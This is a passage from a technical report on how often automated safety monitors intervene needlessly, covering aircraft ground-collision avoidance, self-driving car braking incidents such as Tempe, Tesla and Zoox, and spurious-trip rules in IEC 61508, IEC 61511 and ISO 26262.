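The system could already block activations inside rectangles drawn around known runways. In the recordings from March 2021, switching this feature on reduced activations from 3,482 to 1,819 and the share of flights affected from 60% to 34%. Many of the remaining activations occurred just outside the rectangles, while student pilots practised landing and taking off again. An automatic pull-up at that point could endanger the aircraft. Larger rectangles would block more of these activations, but the system would then prevent fewer crashes near airports.

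The count has errors in both directions. Position errors sometimes placed an aircraft beside the runway it was using, and in a few flights the recorded altitude falsely dropped to almost zero within seconds. An onboard system with better sensors might not have activated then. But we cannot tell from the recordings how pilots would have reacted, or whether a pull-up would have led to another activation. Hook and colleagues also judged some activations to be warranted, as when a pilot practised emergency landings away from a runway, but these are nuisances when judged by outcome, because the flights ended safely.

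In more than 60,000 simulated emergencies, the system prevented 98.5% of crashes, but most activations left a comfortable gap between the aircraft and the ground. Hook and colleagues conclude that the system protects very well but needs further adjustment because it activates too often. The F-16's developers would have considered these priorities reversed, since they ranked avoiding interference above avoiding collisions.

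Another FAA-sponsored report, *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), proposes a goal for light aircraft of one nuisance activation per 1,000 flight hours when cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountainous terrain. It would allow up to one per ten hours during continuous low flying in the mountains. The rate of two per hour around Van Nuys is 20 times the looser limit, although neither limit was written for training flights around an airport.

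The proposal also compares harms using a risk ratio, which is the risk of hitting the ground with the system, including any collisions it causes, divided by the risk without it. Suppose 100 aircraft would hit the ground without the system. If 10 still do with it, and it causes 5 further crashes, the ratio is 0.15. A ratio below 1 means the system makes flying safer overall. But needless pull-ups that end safely do not affect the ratio, however many there are, so LeClair and colleagues need a separate limit for nuisances. They note that pilots often ignore or disable terrain systems that give too many needless alerts.

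Flight tests of a version of NASA's system lasted 61.3 hours, and the testers describe them as showing low-nuisance operation. Even with no nuisance activations, 61.3 hours would establish with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one in 20 hours. Establishing a rate below one in 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 hours without a nuisance activation. The main advantage of the method used by Hook and colleagues is that replayed recordings can supply that many hours at low cost.

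Certified autopilots in light aircraft generally pull less than 2 g. In their tests, LeClair and colleagues found that such a gentle pull may still allow a late recovery if the system can also escape by turning left or right. The low speed of these aircraft helps as well. In a 30-degree dive at 50 metres per second, a 2 g recovery has to start only about one second earlier than a 5 g recovery, compared with nearly four seconds earlier for the fighter.

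### What each approach leaves out

A comparison of harms usually assumes that the monitor stays on. If needless interventions lead people to switch it off, the monitor that does better in the comparison can prevent fewer accidents. In the earlier example, one threshold catches 91% of dangerous situations and the other 75%. Suppose half the drivers switch off the first monitor because of its false alarms, but only one in ten switches off the second. The first then catches 46% of dangerous situations across all the cars, and the second 68%. The shares of drivers are invented, but they show how the F-16's order of requirements could save more lives than one that put avoiding collisions first.

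This effect can be added to the calculation if somebody measures how often people switch the monitor off at different nuisance rates. The interviews with 15 test pilots do not provide these measurements. Distrust may also have effects that are harder to measure, such as when a driver leaves the monitor on but resists its braking.

Adding up harms also obscures who suffers them. In the table of illustrative harms, the monitor was worth having when one needless stop in 1,000 caused a rear-end collision, because it produced 100 units of benefit and 18 units of harm. If the benefit goes to pedestrians and the harm to drivers behind the car, the total is still favourable, but those drivers bear a risk they did not choose. A developer can report the harm to each group separately and set a limit for each. These limits will often require a lower nuisance rate than the total alone would.

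Asking users what they will accept has the opposite weakness, because it counts only the people who can complain. This matters less than usual for the F-16, because the pilot who puts up with the needless pull-ups is also the person most likely to die in a crash. In a car, the driver feels every needless stop, but many of the people the monitor protects are outside. A driver might accept a monitor that brakes for a pedestrian only at the last moment, while the pedestrian would prefer it to brake earlier but cannot change the settings.

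Comfort is also a doubtful guide when people misjudge the danger. If a monitor annoys 1,000 drivers and prevents an accident for one of them, the other 999 know it only as a nuisance. They may ask for a higher threshold even when the present one does less harm overall. Unlike most users, the F-16's test pilots had deliberately flown at the ground and felt how late a recovery could start.

The two approaches can correct some of each other's errors when used together. Comparing harms gives a ceiling on the rate, above which the monitor should not intervene at all. Acceptance can require a much lower rate, but the developer should not raise the threshold so far to achieve it that people outside the vehicle lose protection. When the two approaches conflict, the developer may be able to make the interventions gentler or give the monitor better information, as with the runway rectangles, before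 giving up coverage.

### When no human is on board to object

The main reason the F-16's developers gave for ranking avoiding interference above avoiding collisions was that a pilot who loses patience with the monitor can switch it off. A driverless vehicle or unmanned aircraft has no such pilot, and NASA's system for unmanned aircraft uses a different order. Hook and colleagues list its priorities as human safety, then preventing property damage, then completing the mission. Because nobody is on board, human safety here means the safety of people on the ground and in other aircraft.

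However, a needless intervention may do more harm when there is no pilot to end it. LeClair and colleagues require a way for the pilot to disconnect the system at once, and they expect the pilot to correct most false activations in clear daylight. A driverless car that stops for a false detection may have to wait in the road until a remote operator releases it. If a longer stop makes a rear-end collision more likely, *h* rises and the tolerable rate falls.

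Missed interventions also become more serious. A human driver might notice an obstacle that both the policy and the monitor have missed, but an empty car has nobody to avert the accident. This increases *H*, which raises the tolerable rate. Which effect is larger depends on the vehicle. A small delivery robot that stops on a pavement does little harm, while a lorry that stops in the fast lane of a motorway can do a great deal.

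Removing the pilot shifts the temptation to disable the monitor to the operator, who pays for delayed trips and can change the threshold for a whole fleet with one update. An operator who raises the threshold gives up other people's protection, whereas a pilot who switches off Auto GCAS gives up his own. The operator also has a financial reason to raise it if needless stops are expensive and somebody else bears the cost of accidents. Passengers and other road users may object, but usually after the event and without any control over the setting.

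## Unnecessary braking on public roads

Accident reports, complaints, recalls and injury logs give some evidence of how often cars on public roads brake needlessly and what harm results, but they rarely identify which part of the vehicle commanded the braking. Needless braking is a nuisance intervention only if a separate monitor overrode the driving system. If the driving system itself decided to brake, a motorcyclist who runs into the back of the car suffers the same harm, but the developer has to correct the driving system instead of the monitor.

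### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the impact in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

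| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | The system detected the pedestrian and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | 72 km/h | It switched between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and never predicted that she would enter the car's path |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | It placed her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | It predicted a collision and began to suppress braking |
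| 0.2 | 65 km/h | It stopped suppressing, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 63 km/h | The operator began to steer |

Each time the system reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. Its designers had also not accounted for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It applied whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. During that second, the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, although she received no alert to do so. Uber told the investigators it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres.

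Removing the delay alone would probably not have helped. After the one-second delay, the system braked hard only if it could avoid the collision within its two limits. Otherwise it slowed the car gradually, even if braking hard would have reduced the speed of the impact. The car covered about 22 metres in the last 1.2 seconds before impact. Stopping in that distance from 70 km/h requires a deceleration of about 8.4 m/s², which was above the system's limit but below the roughly 9 m/s² that police estimated the car could achieve on that road.

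A rough calculation suggests that the car would have hit the pedestrian at about 49 km/h instead of 63 if the system had started braking at once, as hard as its limits allowed, and the brakes had responded instantly. If braking could also have built up at 20 m/s³, the limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 35 km/h. The slow build-up therefore mattered about as much as the delay. Limits like these make braking gentler in a false alarm, but they also weaken the response to a real hazard.

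The car did have a separate monitor, Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The reason was incompatibility between the two systems, not false alarms. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that the systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and that the brake module could not set priorities between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and its emergency braking avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 16 km/h in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research, a British test centre, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy and found that a standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

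Neither the monitor nor the driving system braked hard when the situation required it, partly because Uber had designed the system to avoid needless braking. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She was looking down, towards where she had put her phone, for most of the last six seconds, and would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it had she been watching the road. The agency listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. It accepted that a brief delay may be technically reasonable in a system that still produces false alarms, but found that the delay, combined with not braking for an unavoidable collision, reduced safety. KQED's 2018 news report *NTSB* gives Uber's position at the time that the driver, not the system, was supposed to intervene.

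Uber later phased out the delay and let the car brake hard to reduce the severity of a collision. It also moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system has priority, so that Volvo's monitor could stay on. Uber reported no increase in hard braking for falsely detected hazards, but this is weak evidence about the original trade-off because it was by then testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 40 km/h.

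### Tesla's "phantom braking"

In February 2022, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating Tesla cars that slowed down for no apparent reason. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) cites 354 complaints over nine months and lists an estimated 416,000 cars under investigation, all 2021 and 2022 Model 3s and Model Ys. The investigation covered 695,000 cars by the time the agency closed it on 29 June 2026.

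NHTSA's closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), attributes the complaints to Tesla's adaptive cruise control, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. It calls the problem "separate and distinct" from automatic emergency braking, which runs whether or not those functions are on and gives audible and visible warnings when it acts. The complaints are therefore evidence about needless braking by the driving system, not about nuisance interventions by a separate monitor.

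A typical complaint described a loss of 16 to 32 km/h over one to three seconds at motorway speed, with no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many complaints mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Some behaviour in Tesla's data was consistent with its switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars neither stopped nor left their lanes.

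The closing document lists 99 complaints by the end of 2021 and 314 by the day the investigation opened, 40 fewer than the opening document did. It also lists 45 reports for 2024, 19 for 2025 and three for the first half of 2026. The agency received a total of 1,182 complaints, so if all these figures come from the same file, about 800 arrived between the opening and the end of 2023. Tesla itself had 25,731 reports, about 22 for every complaint to the agency.

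NHTSA closed the case because it had found no collisions, the cars had stayed in their lanes, the gap to the vehicle behind had not shrunk much, and reports had fallen steeply. It described the demonstrated hazard as low, but added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect exists. The agency had asked for Tesla's own assessment, which the closing document does not include. Mint (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports that NHTSA thought Tesla's software updates of early 2022 had worked, but the closing document mentions the updates and the later decline in reports without saying that one caused the other.

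The danger of such braking depends partly on the traffic. Suppose a car loses 32 km/h in one second and then holds its speed. If the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², the gap between the cars shrinks by about 16 metres. A driver following at 15 metres would therefore hit the car, while one following at 30 metres would not.

NHTSA has also investigated complaints about separate emergency braking systems. Its *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) lists 69 complaints in a case that ran from September 2023 to December 2024. These systems back up a human driver instead of a learned policy, but they resemble a runtime monitor more than Tesla's cruise control does. The list doesn't show how many activations were needless.

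### Zoox and the motorcyclists

Needless braking by cars from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, led to injuries. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024) describes two crashes in which a Zoox test car, a converted Toyota Highlander, braked suddenly and a motorcyclist ran into the back of it and suffered minor injuries. Both cars were driving themselves, in daylight and in conditions Zoox had designed the system to handle.

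Zoox described two incidents when it filed a recall. In Las Vegas on 24 April 2024, its car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it while a motorcyclist was accelerating, apparently to overtake. According to Claims Journal (2025), this fault could occur when a traffic light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another Zoox car and crossed from its left side to its right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the braking contributed to a crash.

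NHTSA's closing document, *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), attributes the hard braking to the automated driving system as a whole, so it isn't clear whether the command came from the main planner or from a separate safety check inside the system. If it was a safety check, the Las Vegas stop was an over-cautious intervention, since the cyclist was real but the response was too strong.

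NHTSA asked Zoox for data on hard braking, which it identified by thresholds such as the rate of deceleration. It concluded from the data that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions, two more than it had initially known about. All four involved a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or motorcyclist, and three caused injuries. One of the four did not meet the criteria of the agency's crash-reporting order, so a count of mandatory reports alone would have missed it.

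In March 2025, Zoox recalled the software on 258 vehicles, all of which it had updated by November 2024. It told NHTSA that neither fault had recurred after 28 April 2024 and that neither had ever occurred on its driverless robotaxis. It had preliminarily concluded that the faults were not defects and posed no unreasonable risk, because such situations were rare and the harm was slight. Zoox said it filed the recall voluntarily, because of the agency's position and for transparency.

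Zoox assessed the risk by multiplying a small harm by a low probability, while NHTSA considered actual injuries to people outside the car, who had no say in how sensitive its braking was. Neither published how far the 258 vehicles had driven, so outsiders can't check whether the situations were as rare as Zoox believed.

### Injuries to test drivers

People inside the car can also be hurt. In August 2026 the news site TechCrunch analysed injury reports that employers had sent to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports at least 24 injuries from sudden braking or swerving at the robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox in 2024 and 2025. According to Internet Info Agency's *Waymo and Zoox Self-Driving Test Cars Cause Over 24 Injuries* (2026), 16 were among drivers who worked for Waymo's contractors and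 up to eight were at Zoox. The injuries included sprains, back pain and whiplash.

According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025 in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, mostly from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after an unexplained stop. At least two other Waymo stops had no clear reason, so the system may have detected an obstacle that wasn't there. Zoox drivers described repeated abrupt braking, sometimes for nonexistent road debris. These stops were spurious interventions if a separate monitor made them, but none of the accounts identifies the component that braked.

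Some of the sudden stops happened during what the companies' drivers call a "nogo", in which an internal problem shuts down all the autonomous systems. These stops resemble a runtime monitor's override more closely than the other cases do, because something in the vehicle detects a problem and ends automated driving. BGR does not say what detects the problem or what applies the brakes. Such a stop may have been needed even if the road was empty. If the steering computer had failed, the car needed to stop, though perhaps less abruptly, but if a faulty sensor had falsely reported a failure, the stop was spurious.

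Waymo replied that safety is its main priority and pointed to the tens of millions of miles it has driven with human operators. Zoox said that it takes worker injuries seriously, that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were minimal compared with the millions of test miles driven. Both companies are right that distance matters. Estrada (2026) notes in *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* that injuries rose as the companies expanded and drove more test miles, so the increase doesn't show that the software got worse.

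Injuries per mile do not measure how often vehicles brake needlessly. Sixteen injuries in 20 million miles, for example, would be one every 1.25 million miles (2 million kilometres), but needless stops could be a thousand times more frequent if only one in a thousand injures someone. Some of the 16 injuries may also have come from stops that prevented a crash.

### What the records leave out

The most obvious gap is the distance driven with the driver-assistance functions on, which NHTSA did not publish for Tesla. It counted 25,900 incidents after removing duplicates. If each of the 695,000 cars drove 10,000 kilometres a year for four years with the functions on, there would be one reported incident per 1.1 million kilometres. If the functions were on for only a tenth of that distance, and drivers reported one incident in 100, the true rate would be one per 1,100 kilometres. Both sets of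 assumptions fit the published count, although the rates differ by a factor of 1,000.

Reporting rates also change over time. Complaints about Tesla more than tripled in the first weeks of 2022, and NHTSA notes that they coincided with a recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage. The later decline could mean that the updates worked, but drivers may also have grown used to the braking or stopped using cruise control. Injury logs and crash reports are less sensitive to publicity, but they omit needless stops that caused no injury or damage. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of those 25 followed needless braking, and the list would not include a needless stop with no car close behind.

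A field study can fill both of these gaps. Researchers record every automatic braking event in a fleet, with video and the distance driven, and reviewers classify each event as needed or not. NHTSA partly followed this approach when it asked Zoox to report all hard braking above set thresholds, but it published the number of resulting collisions without the number of braking events, the share that were needless or the distance driven. Deceleration thresholds would also exclude many milder events like those Tesla drivers complained about.

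Estimating how many crashes are prevented by the same sensitivity that causes unnecessary braking requires comparing similar vehicles with and without the monitor, or with different thresholds, because even a complete log of braking events doesn't contain this information. If a monitor halved a crash rate of one per million kilometres, the fleets with and without it would each have to drive about 47 million kilometres for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

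Without such a comparison, a fall in complaints can hide a loss of protection. In the earlier example of a detector with danger scores, the higher threshold removed four-fifths of the false alarms but nearly tripled the missed dangers. If complaints fell by the same proportion as false alarms, a regulator who relied on complaints would conclude that the problem was nearly solved. The additional crashes would be filed separately as failures to brake, and investigators might not connect them with the update.

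## Spurious trips in process-industry safety standards

In the process industry, designers must set a maximum rate of spurious trips (activations without a demand) for each safety function before they build it. Engineers have had formulas for predicting the spurious trip rate since at least 2002. Records from public roads, by contrast, don't give a rate of needless braking.

Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) govern this work. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 adapts it for the process industry. The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is still current. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists a third edition as expected in early 2027, and voting on Part 2 closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). A February catalogue entry for IEC 61511 lists the 2016 edition of Part 1 with a 2017 amendment (IEC, 2026).

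### Why a needless shutdown counts as a "safe failure"

IEC 61508 sorts failures by their effect. A dangerous failure prevents the system from responding to a demand. A safe failure triggers the safety function without a demand, or makes that more likely, and so puts the plant into a safe state or keeps it there. The same fault can be safe or dangerous depending on the equipment. For example, losing hydraulic supply to a valve is a safe failure if the valve closes when the supply fails, and a dangerous one if the valve needs the supply to close (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2009, *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*).

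The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4, with 4 the most reliable. For a function that rarely has to act, level 2 means an average probability of between 0.1% and 1% that it fails to act when needed, and each higher level divides those limits by ten. Spurious trips don't affect this probability, so a function that shut the plant down every week could still meet the target for level 4.

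Spurious trips do affect a second measure, the safe failure fraction, but they count in the design's favour:

safe failure fraction = (*λ*<sub>S</sub> + *λ*<sub>DD</sub>) / (*λ*<sub>S</sub> + *λ*<sub>DD</sub> + *λ*<sub>DU</sub>).

Here *λ*<sub>S</sub> is the rate of safe failures, *λ*<sub>DD</sub> the rate of dangerous failures that automatic self-tests detect, and *λ*<sub>DU</sub> the rate of dangerous failures that those tests miss. The fraction limits the level a design can be given, however good its calculated reliability. For a simple device without a backup, the highest level allowed is 1 for a fraction below 60%, 2 for 60 to 90%, and 3 for more than 90%.

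Suppose such a device has one hidden dangerous failure and one safe failure per million hours, and no self-tests. Its safe failure fraction is 50%, so it can't exceed level 1. A redesign that raises safe failures to 19 per million hours would raise the fraction to 95% and the limit to level 3, even though the device would miss as many demands as before and trip 19 times as often. Lundteigen and Rausand (2006), in *Assessment of Hardware Safety Integrity Requirements*, noticed this loophole in the standard's first edition and thought the drafters probably hadn't intended it.

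The first edition's definition of a safe failure could also include faults with no effect. The second edition excludes them but still counts a failure that causes a spurious trip as safe. The draft third edition (IEC, 2025) keeps an annex on calculating the safe failure fraction.

Requiring a minimum of self-tests or backup channels, regardless of the calculated reliability, gives some protection when the calculation is wrong. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that the calculation covers only random hardware failures, usually leaves out software and relies on uncertain data.

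The safe failure fraction (SFF) is a doubtful way to set that minimum. *I Think I Might Be Losing My Faith in SFF*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, compares two items. The well-made one has 50 dangerous failures per billion hours, which is reliable enough for level 3, but it needs extra self-tests or a backup to satisfy the fraction. The cheap one has 5,000 dangerous failures per billion hours, but it satisfies the fraction because self-tests catch 99% of them, leaving the same 50 undetected. If the plant shuts down whenever a self-test finds a fault, the cheap item also causes 4,950 needless shutdowns per billion hours.

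### The rate for one, two and three channels

Clause 10.3.2 of IEC 61511 partly corrects this imbalance by requiring a maximum spurious trip rate for each safety function. But as Ye points out, neither standard gives a formula for the rate, and safety engineers often overlook the requirement because they concentrate on the integrity level.

The calculation depends on how many channels, such as pressure sensors, a function has and how many of them must call for a shutdown. It uses three quantities:

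- *λ* is the rate at which one channel fails in a way that calls for a shutdown.
- *β* is the share of those failures with a common cause that affects all the channels at once.
- *m* is the average time needed to repair a failed channel.

With one channel, every such failure stops the plant, so the spurious trip rate is *λ*. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either channel can stop the plant, so the rate is about 2*λ*. This is slightly too high because it counts a common-cause failure of both channels as two trips instead of one, so Lundteigen and Rausand use (2 − *β*)*λ*.

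In a two-out-of-three arrangement, a single failed channel can't stop the plant. The derivation has four steps:

1. One of the three channels fails independently, at a rate of 3(1 − *β*)*λ*.
2. During the *m* hours of repair, one of the other two also fails, with a probability of about 2(1 − *β*)*λm*.
3. Multiplying these gives 6(1 − *β*)²*λ*²*m*, the rate of trips from independent failures.
4. Common-cause failures trip the system directly, which adds *βλ*.

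The total is 6(1 − *β*)²*λ*²*m* + *βλ*. It assumes that repairs are short compared with the time between failures.

Suppose each channel has 5 spurious failures per million hours, 5% of them have a common cause and repairs take 24 hours. For comparison, the last column of the table shows the probability of missing a demand, calculated with Vatn's formulas. This calculation assumes one hidden dangerous failure per million hours in each channel, a yearly test and the same 5% share of common-cause failures.

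| Arrangement | Spurious trips per million hours | Average time between trips | Probability of missing a demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 5 | 23 years | 0.44% |
| One-out-of-two | 10 | 11 years | 0.024% |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.25 | 450 years | 0.029% |

Adding a second channel makes the function much less likely to miss a demand but doubles the spurious trips. Adding a third channel and requiring a majority vote removes nearly all of those trips with little loss of protection. Majority voting is the process industry's main way of reducing both missed demands and spurious trips.

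Common causes produce almost 99% of the remaining trips, at 0.25 per million hours compared with 0.003 from independent failures. Faster repairs would therefore prevent very few trips, and even lengthening repairs from one day to ten would raise the total only to 0.28. But if common causes accounted for 50% of each channel's spurious failures, the rate would be 2.5 per million hours, and three voting channels would only halve the trip rate of a single channel.

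The 5% share is uncertain. *IEC 61511 is Wrong About Systematic Failures*, a blog post, cites a report from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF that recommends 11 to 20% for many common safety devices, whereas IEC 61508 gives 1 to 10%. At 20%, the example's rate is four times as high, at 1 per million hours. Data on missed demands may not help to estimate the share. Lundteigen and Rausand note that a stuck actuator can prevent a valve from closing but can't make it close too early, so missed demands and spurious trips need separate estimates.

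SINTEF's own formula also doubles the common-cause term for two-out-of-three voting, which raises the example's 0.25 to 0.5. The usual formula assumes that a common cause disables all three channels, but any two are enough to trip the system, and there are three possible pairs.

### Trips that voting does not remove

A safety function's spurious trip rate is the sum of the rates of all its parts, including those outside the channels. Ye's example has three pressure sensors with a two-out-of-three vote, one logic unit and two valves in the same pipe. Closing either valve stops the flow, so the valves are a one-out-of-two arrangement. If each valve also closes spuriously 5 times per million hours, the sensors and valves together cause 10.25 trips per million hours. With a single sensor, they would cause 15. The vote therefore reduces the sensors' trips by 95%, but the combined total by only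 about a third.

False demands can cause spurious trips even when no detector has failed. Three working flame detectors will all respond to the same welder's torch, so voting can't filter it out. Lundteigen and Rausand multiply the rate of false demands by the probability that the function works and add the result to the total spurious trip rate, so a more reliable function trips on slightly more false demands. If someone welds in view of the detectors once a year, this causes about 114 trips per million hours, more than 400 times the 0.25 from failed detectors. A better detector or a rule about welding would help far more than another channel.

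### When a "safe" failure causes harm

In the term "safe failure", "safe" describes the state the plant ends up in, but shutting down and restarting can be dangerous. Hauge and colleagues write that safe failures are "by no means without consequences". A shutdown may force the operator to burn off gas. Staff then have to investigate the trip and restart the plant, which gives them more opportunities to make mistakes. Stopping and restarting also strains the equipment.

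These risks depend on the trip rate. Suppose a plant has 200 safety functions and one restart in 1,000 leads to a serious accident. If each function trips at the one-out-of-two rate of 10 per million hours, the plant restarts 17 or 18 times a year and has such an accident every 57 years on average. At the two-out-of-three rate, it restarts less than once every two years and has such an accident every 2,250 years on average.

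A trip can also create a demand on another safety function. Lundteigen and Rausand mention the spurious closure of a valve on the outlet of a production separator, a vessel that separates oil, gas and water. If fluid keeps flowing in, the vessel fills or its pressure rises. A second safety function then has to stop the inflow, and the first function's failure is safe only if the second works.

Frequent trips may also lead operators to bypass the function, temporarily or permanently, as Ye warns. A bypass can add more risk than the failures that engineers include in their calculations. The two-out-of-three function in the table has a 0.029% probability of missing a demand, within the range for level 3. If operators bypass it for 88 hours a year, or 1% of the time, the average probability rises to about 1.03%, which is level 1. Operators may take other precautions during a bypass they know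 about, but staff sometimes forget to remove one after maintenance, which leaves the plant unprotected without anyone knowing to take precautions.

ISO/TR 12489, the petroleum industry's technical report on reliability analysis, covers these trips more fully than IEC 61508 does. According to Lundteigen and Rausand, it calls for a balance between safety and production, supported by an analysis. It also uses the term "critical safe failure" for a failure that triggers the safety action, which marks the event as serious despite the word "safe". In practice, the analysis compares the trip rate with the probability of missing a demand, as in the table. However, describing this as a balance between safety and production understates the case for fewer trips, because restarts and bypasses put people at risk as well as costing money.

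### What carries over to a learned policy's monitor

The requirement in IEC 61511 is easy to apply to runtime monitors. A developer could set a maximum nuisance rate for each of a monitor's functions, such as braking for obstacles or stopping after a camera failure, before choosing thresholds. Adding up the nuisance rates from sensors, logic and brakes also works for a car, and shows which part is worth improving.

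The voting formulas apply only to spurious interventions caused by random hardware faults, such as a broken LiDAR that reports an obstacle that isn't there. The formulas assume that such faults occur at a constant average rate, whatever the machine is doing, and that a repair removes them.

An over-cautious intervention has neither property. In the neighbouring-lane experiment, the monitor stopped the car in nine runs out of ten with nothing broken, so there was nothing to repair. Three identical copies of that monitor, reading the same data, would have stopped it in the same nine runs. This corresponds to a common-cause share of 100% in the formula, which makes the rate for three channels *λ*, the same as for one. Channels with different designs, such as Mobileye's, can have a lower rate, but only if they don't share flaws.

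The monitor also has no constant spurious trip rate to enter. Suppose it always brakes for one particular hedge, and in a fleet of 1,000 cars, ten pass that hedge twice a day and the others never do. The fleet averages one needless stop per car every 50 days, but all the stops happen in those ten cars. If the operator sends more cars along that road, the rate rises even though the monitor has not changed.

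IEC 61508 defines a systematic failure as one with a definite cause, which engineers can remove only by changing the design, the procedures or something else that produced it. Hauge and colleagues count a sensor's failure to distinguish true demands from false ones as systematic. Under the standard, however, engineers quantify only random hardware failures and control systematic ones through good practice. A nuisance rate calculated this way would therefore leave out most over-cautious interventions, which are systematic.

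Hauge and colleagues report that manufacturers in the process industry often predict failure rates at least ten times lower than those seen in operation, partly because they leave out systematic failures. Hauge and colleagues prefer rates based on operating records, which include at least some of these failures. For a runtime monitor in a self-driving car, the equivalent is a count of nuisance interventions on the roads where the car will drive.

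Developers have more reason to avoid copying the safe failure fraction than any other part of the standard. If a developer defines standing still as a car's safe state, every hardware fault that triggers the brakes counts as a safe failure, even though a car stopped in a live lane may be in more danger than it was before. The fraction would then improve as the car made more needless emergency stops.

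## Unneeded interventions in road-vehicle and aviation standards

A needless shutdown counts as a safe failure under IEC 61508, but needless braking can count as a hazard under the road-vehicle standards because a car that stops in traffic may be hit from behind. ISO 26262 covers needless braking caused by a malfunction, and ISO 21448 covers needless braking when nothing has failed. Regulators add a few track tests, and aviation has its own documents on runtime assurance and machine learning.

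### Rating unintended braking under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is the functional safety standard for electronics and software in road vehicles, and its second edition dates from 2018. Engineers ask what would happen if a function failed to act, acted when it shouldn't, or acted too strongly. They then rate each hazardous event on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
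- Exposure runs from E0 to E4, where E4 means a driving situation that takes up more than about 10% of operating time.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means that fewer than 90% of the people involved could avoid the harm. These people include other drivers.

The three ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D. When no rating is zero, the standard's table gives the same result as adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For lower totals, ordinary quality management is enough.

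Suppose two cars travel 20 metres apart at 90 km/h, and a fault makes the front car brake at 9 m/s² until it stops. The driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds, brakes at 7 m/s² and hits the front car with a speed difference of about 54 km/h. If the front car can brake at full force for only half a second, it loses 16 km/h, the gap shrinks by about 7 metres and the cars don't touch. A driver following at 5 metres would hit the front car, but with a speed difference of 16 km/h.

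| Unintended braking at 90 km/h (illustrative ratings) | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full force until the car stops | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| Full force for half a second | S1 | E4 | C2 | A |

Analysts can disagree about such ratings. If one decides that drivers follow this closely only 5% of the time, exposure falls to E3 and the first row becomes level C.

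The half-second limit doesn't remove the need for level D work, because the standard requires engineers to rate the hazard as if the system's own safety mechanisms were absent. The software that enforces the limit must meet level D, since nothing else prevents a full stop. The limit does allow the much larger obstacle-detection software, which may include a neural network, to meet a lower level with respect to needless braking.

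The braking limit also applies when the danger is real. If the driver doesn't react, a car that approaches a stationary queue at 90 km/h and brakes for only half a second hits it at about 74 km/h. Uber's limits on braking in Tempe had a similar drawback. A designer can reduce the risk by lifting the limit once a separate sensor channel confirms the obstacle, provided the two channels rarely have the same error.

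ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware faults that violate a safety goal, and these can cover some spurious interventions. The usual target is fewer than one such fault per 100 million hours at level D, and fewer than one per 10 million hours at levels B and C. If "no unintended full braking" is a safety goal, a hardware fault that triggers full braking counts against the target, whereas IEC 61508 would count a similar fault as safe. But the target does not limit the overall nuisance rate. The monitor that made 0.36 nuisance interventions an hour could still meet the level D target if none of them came from a hardware fault, even though its nuisance rate is 36 million times the target figure.

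### When switching off is not safe

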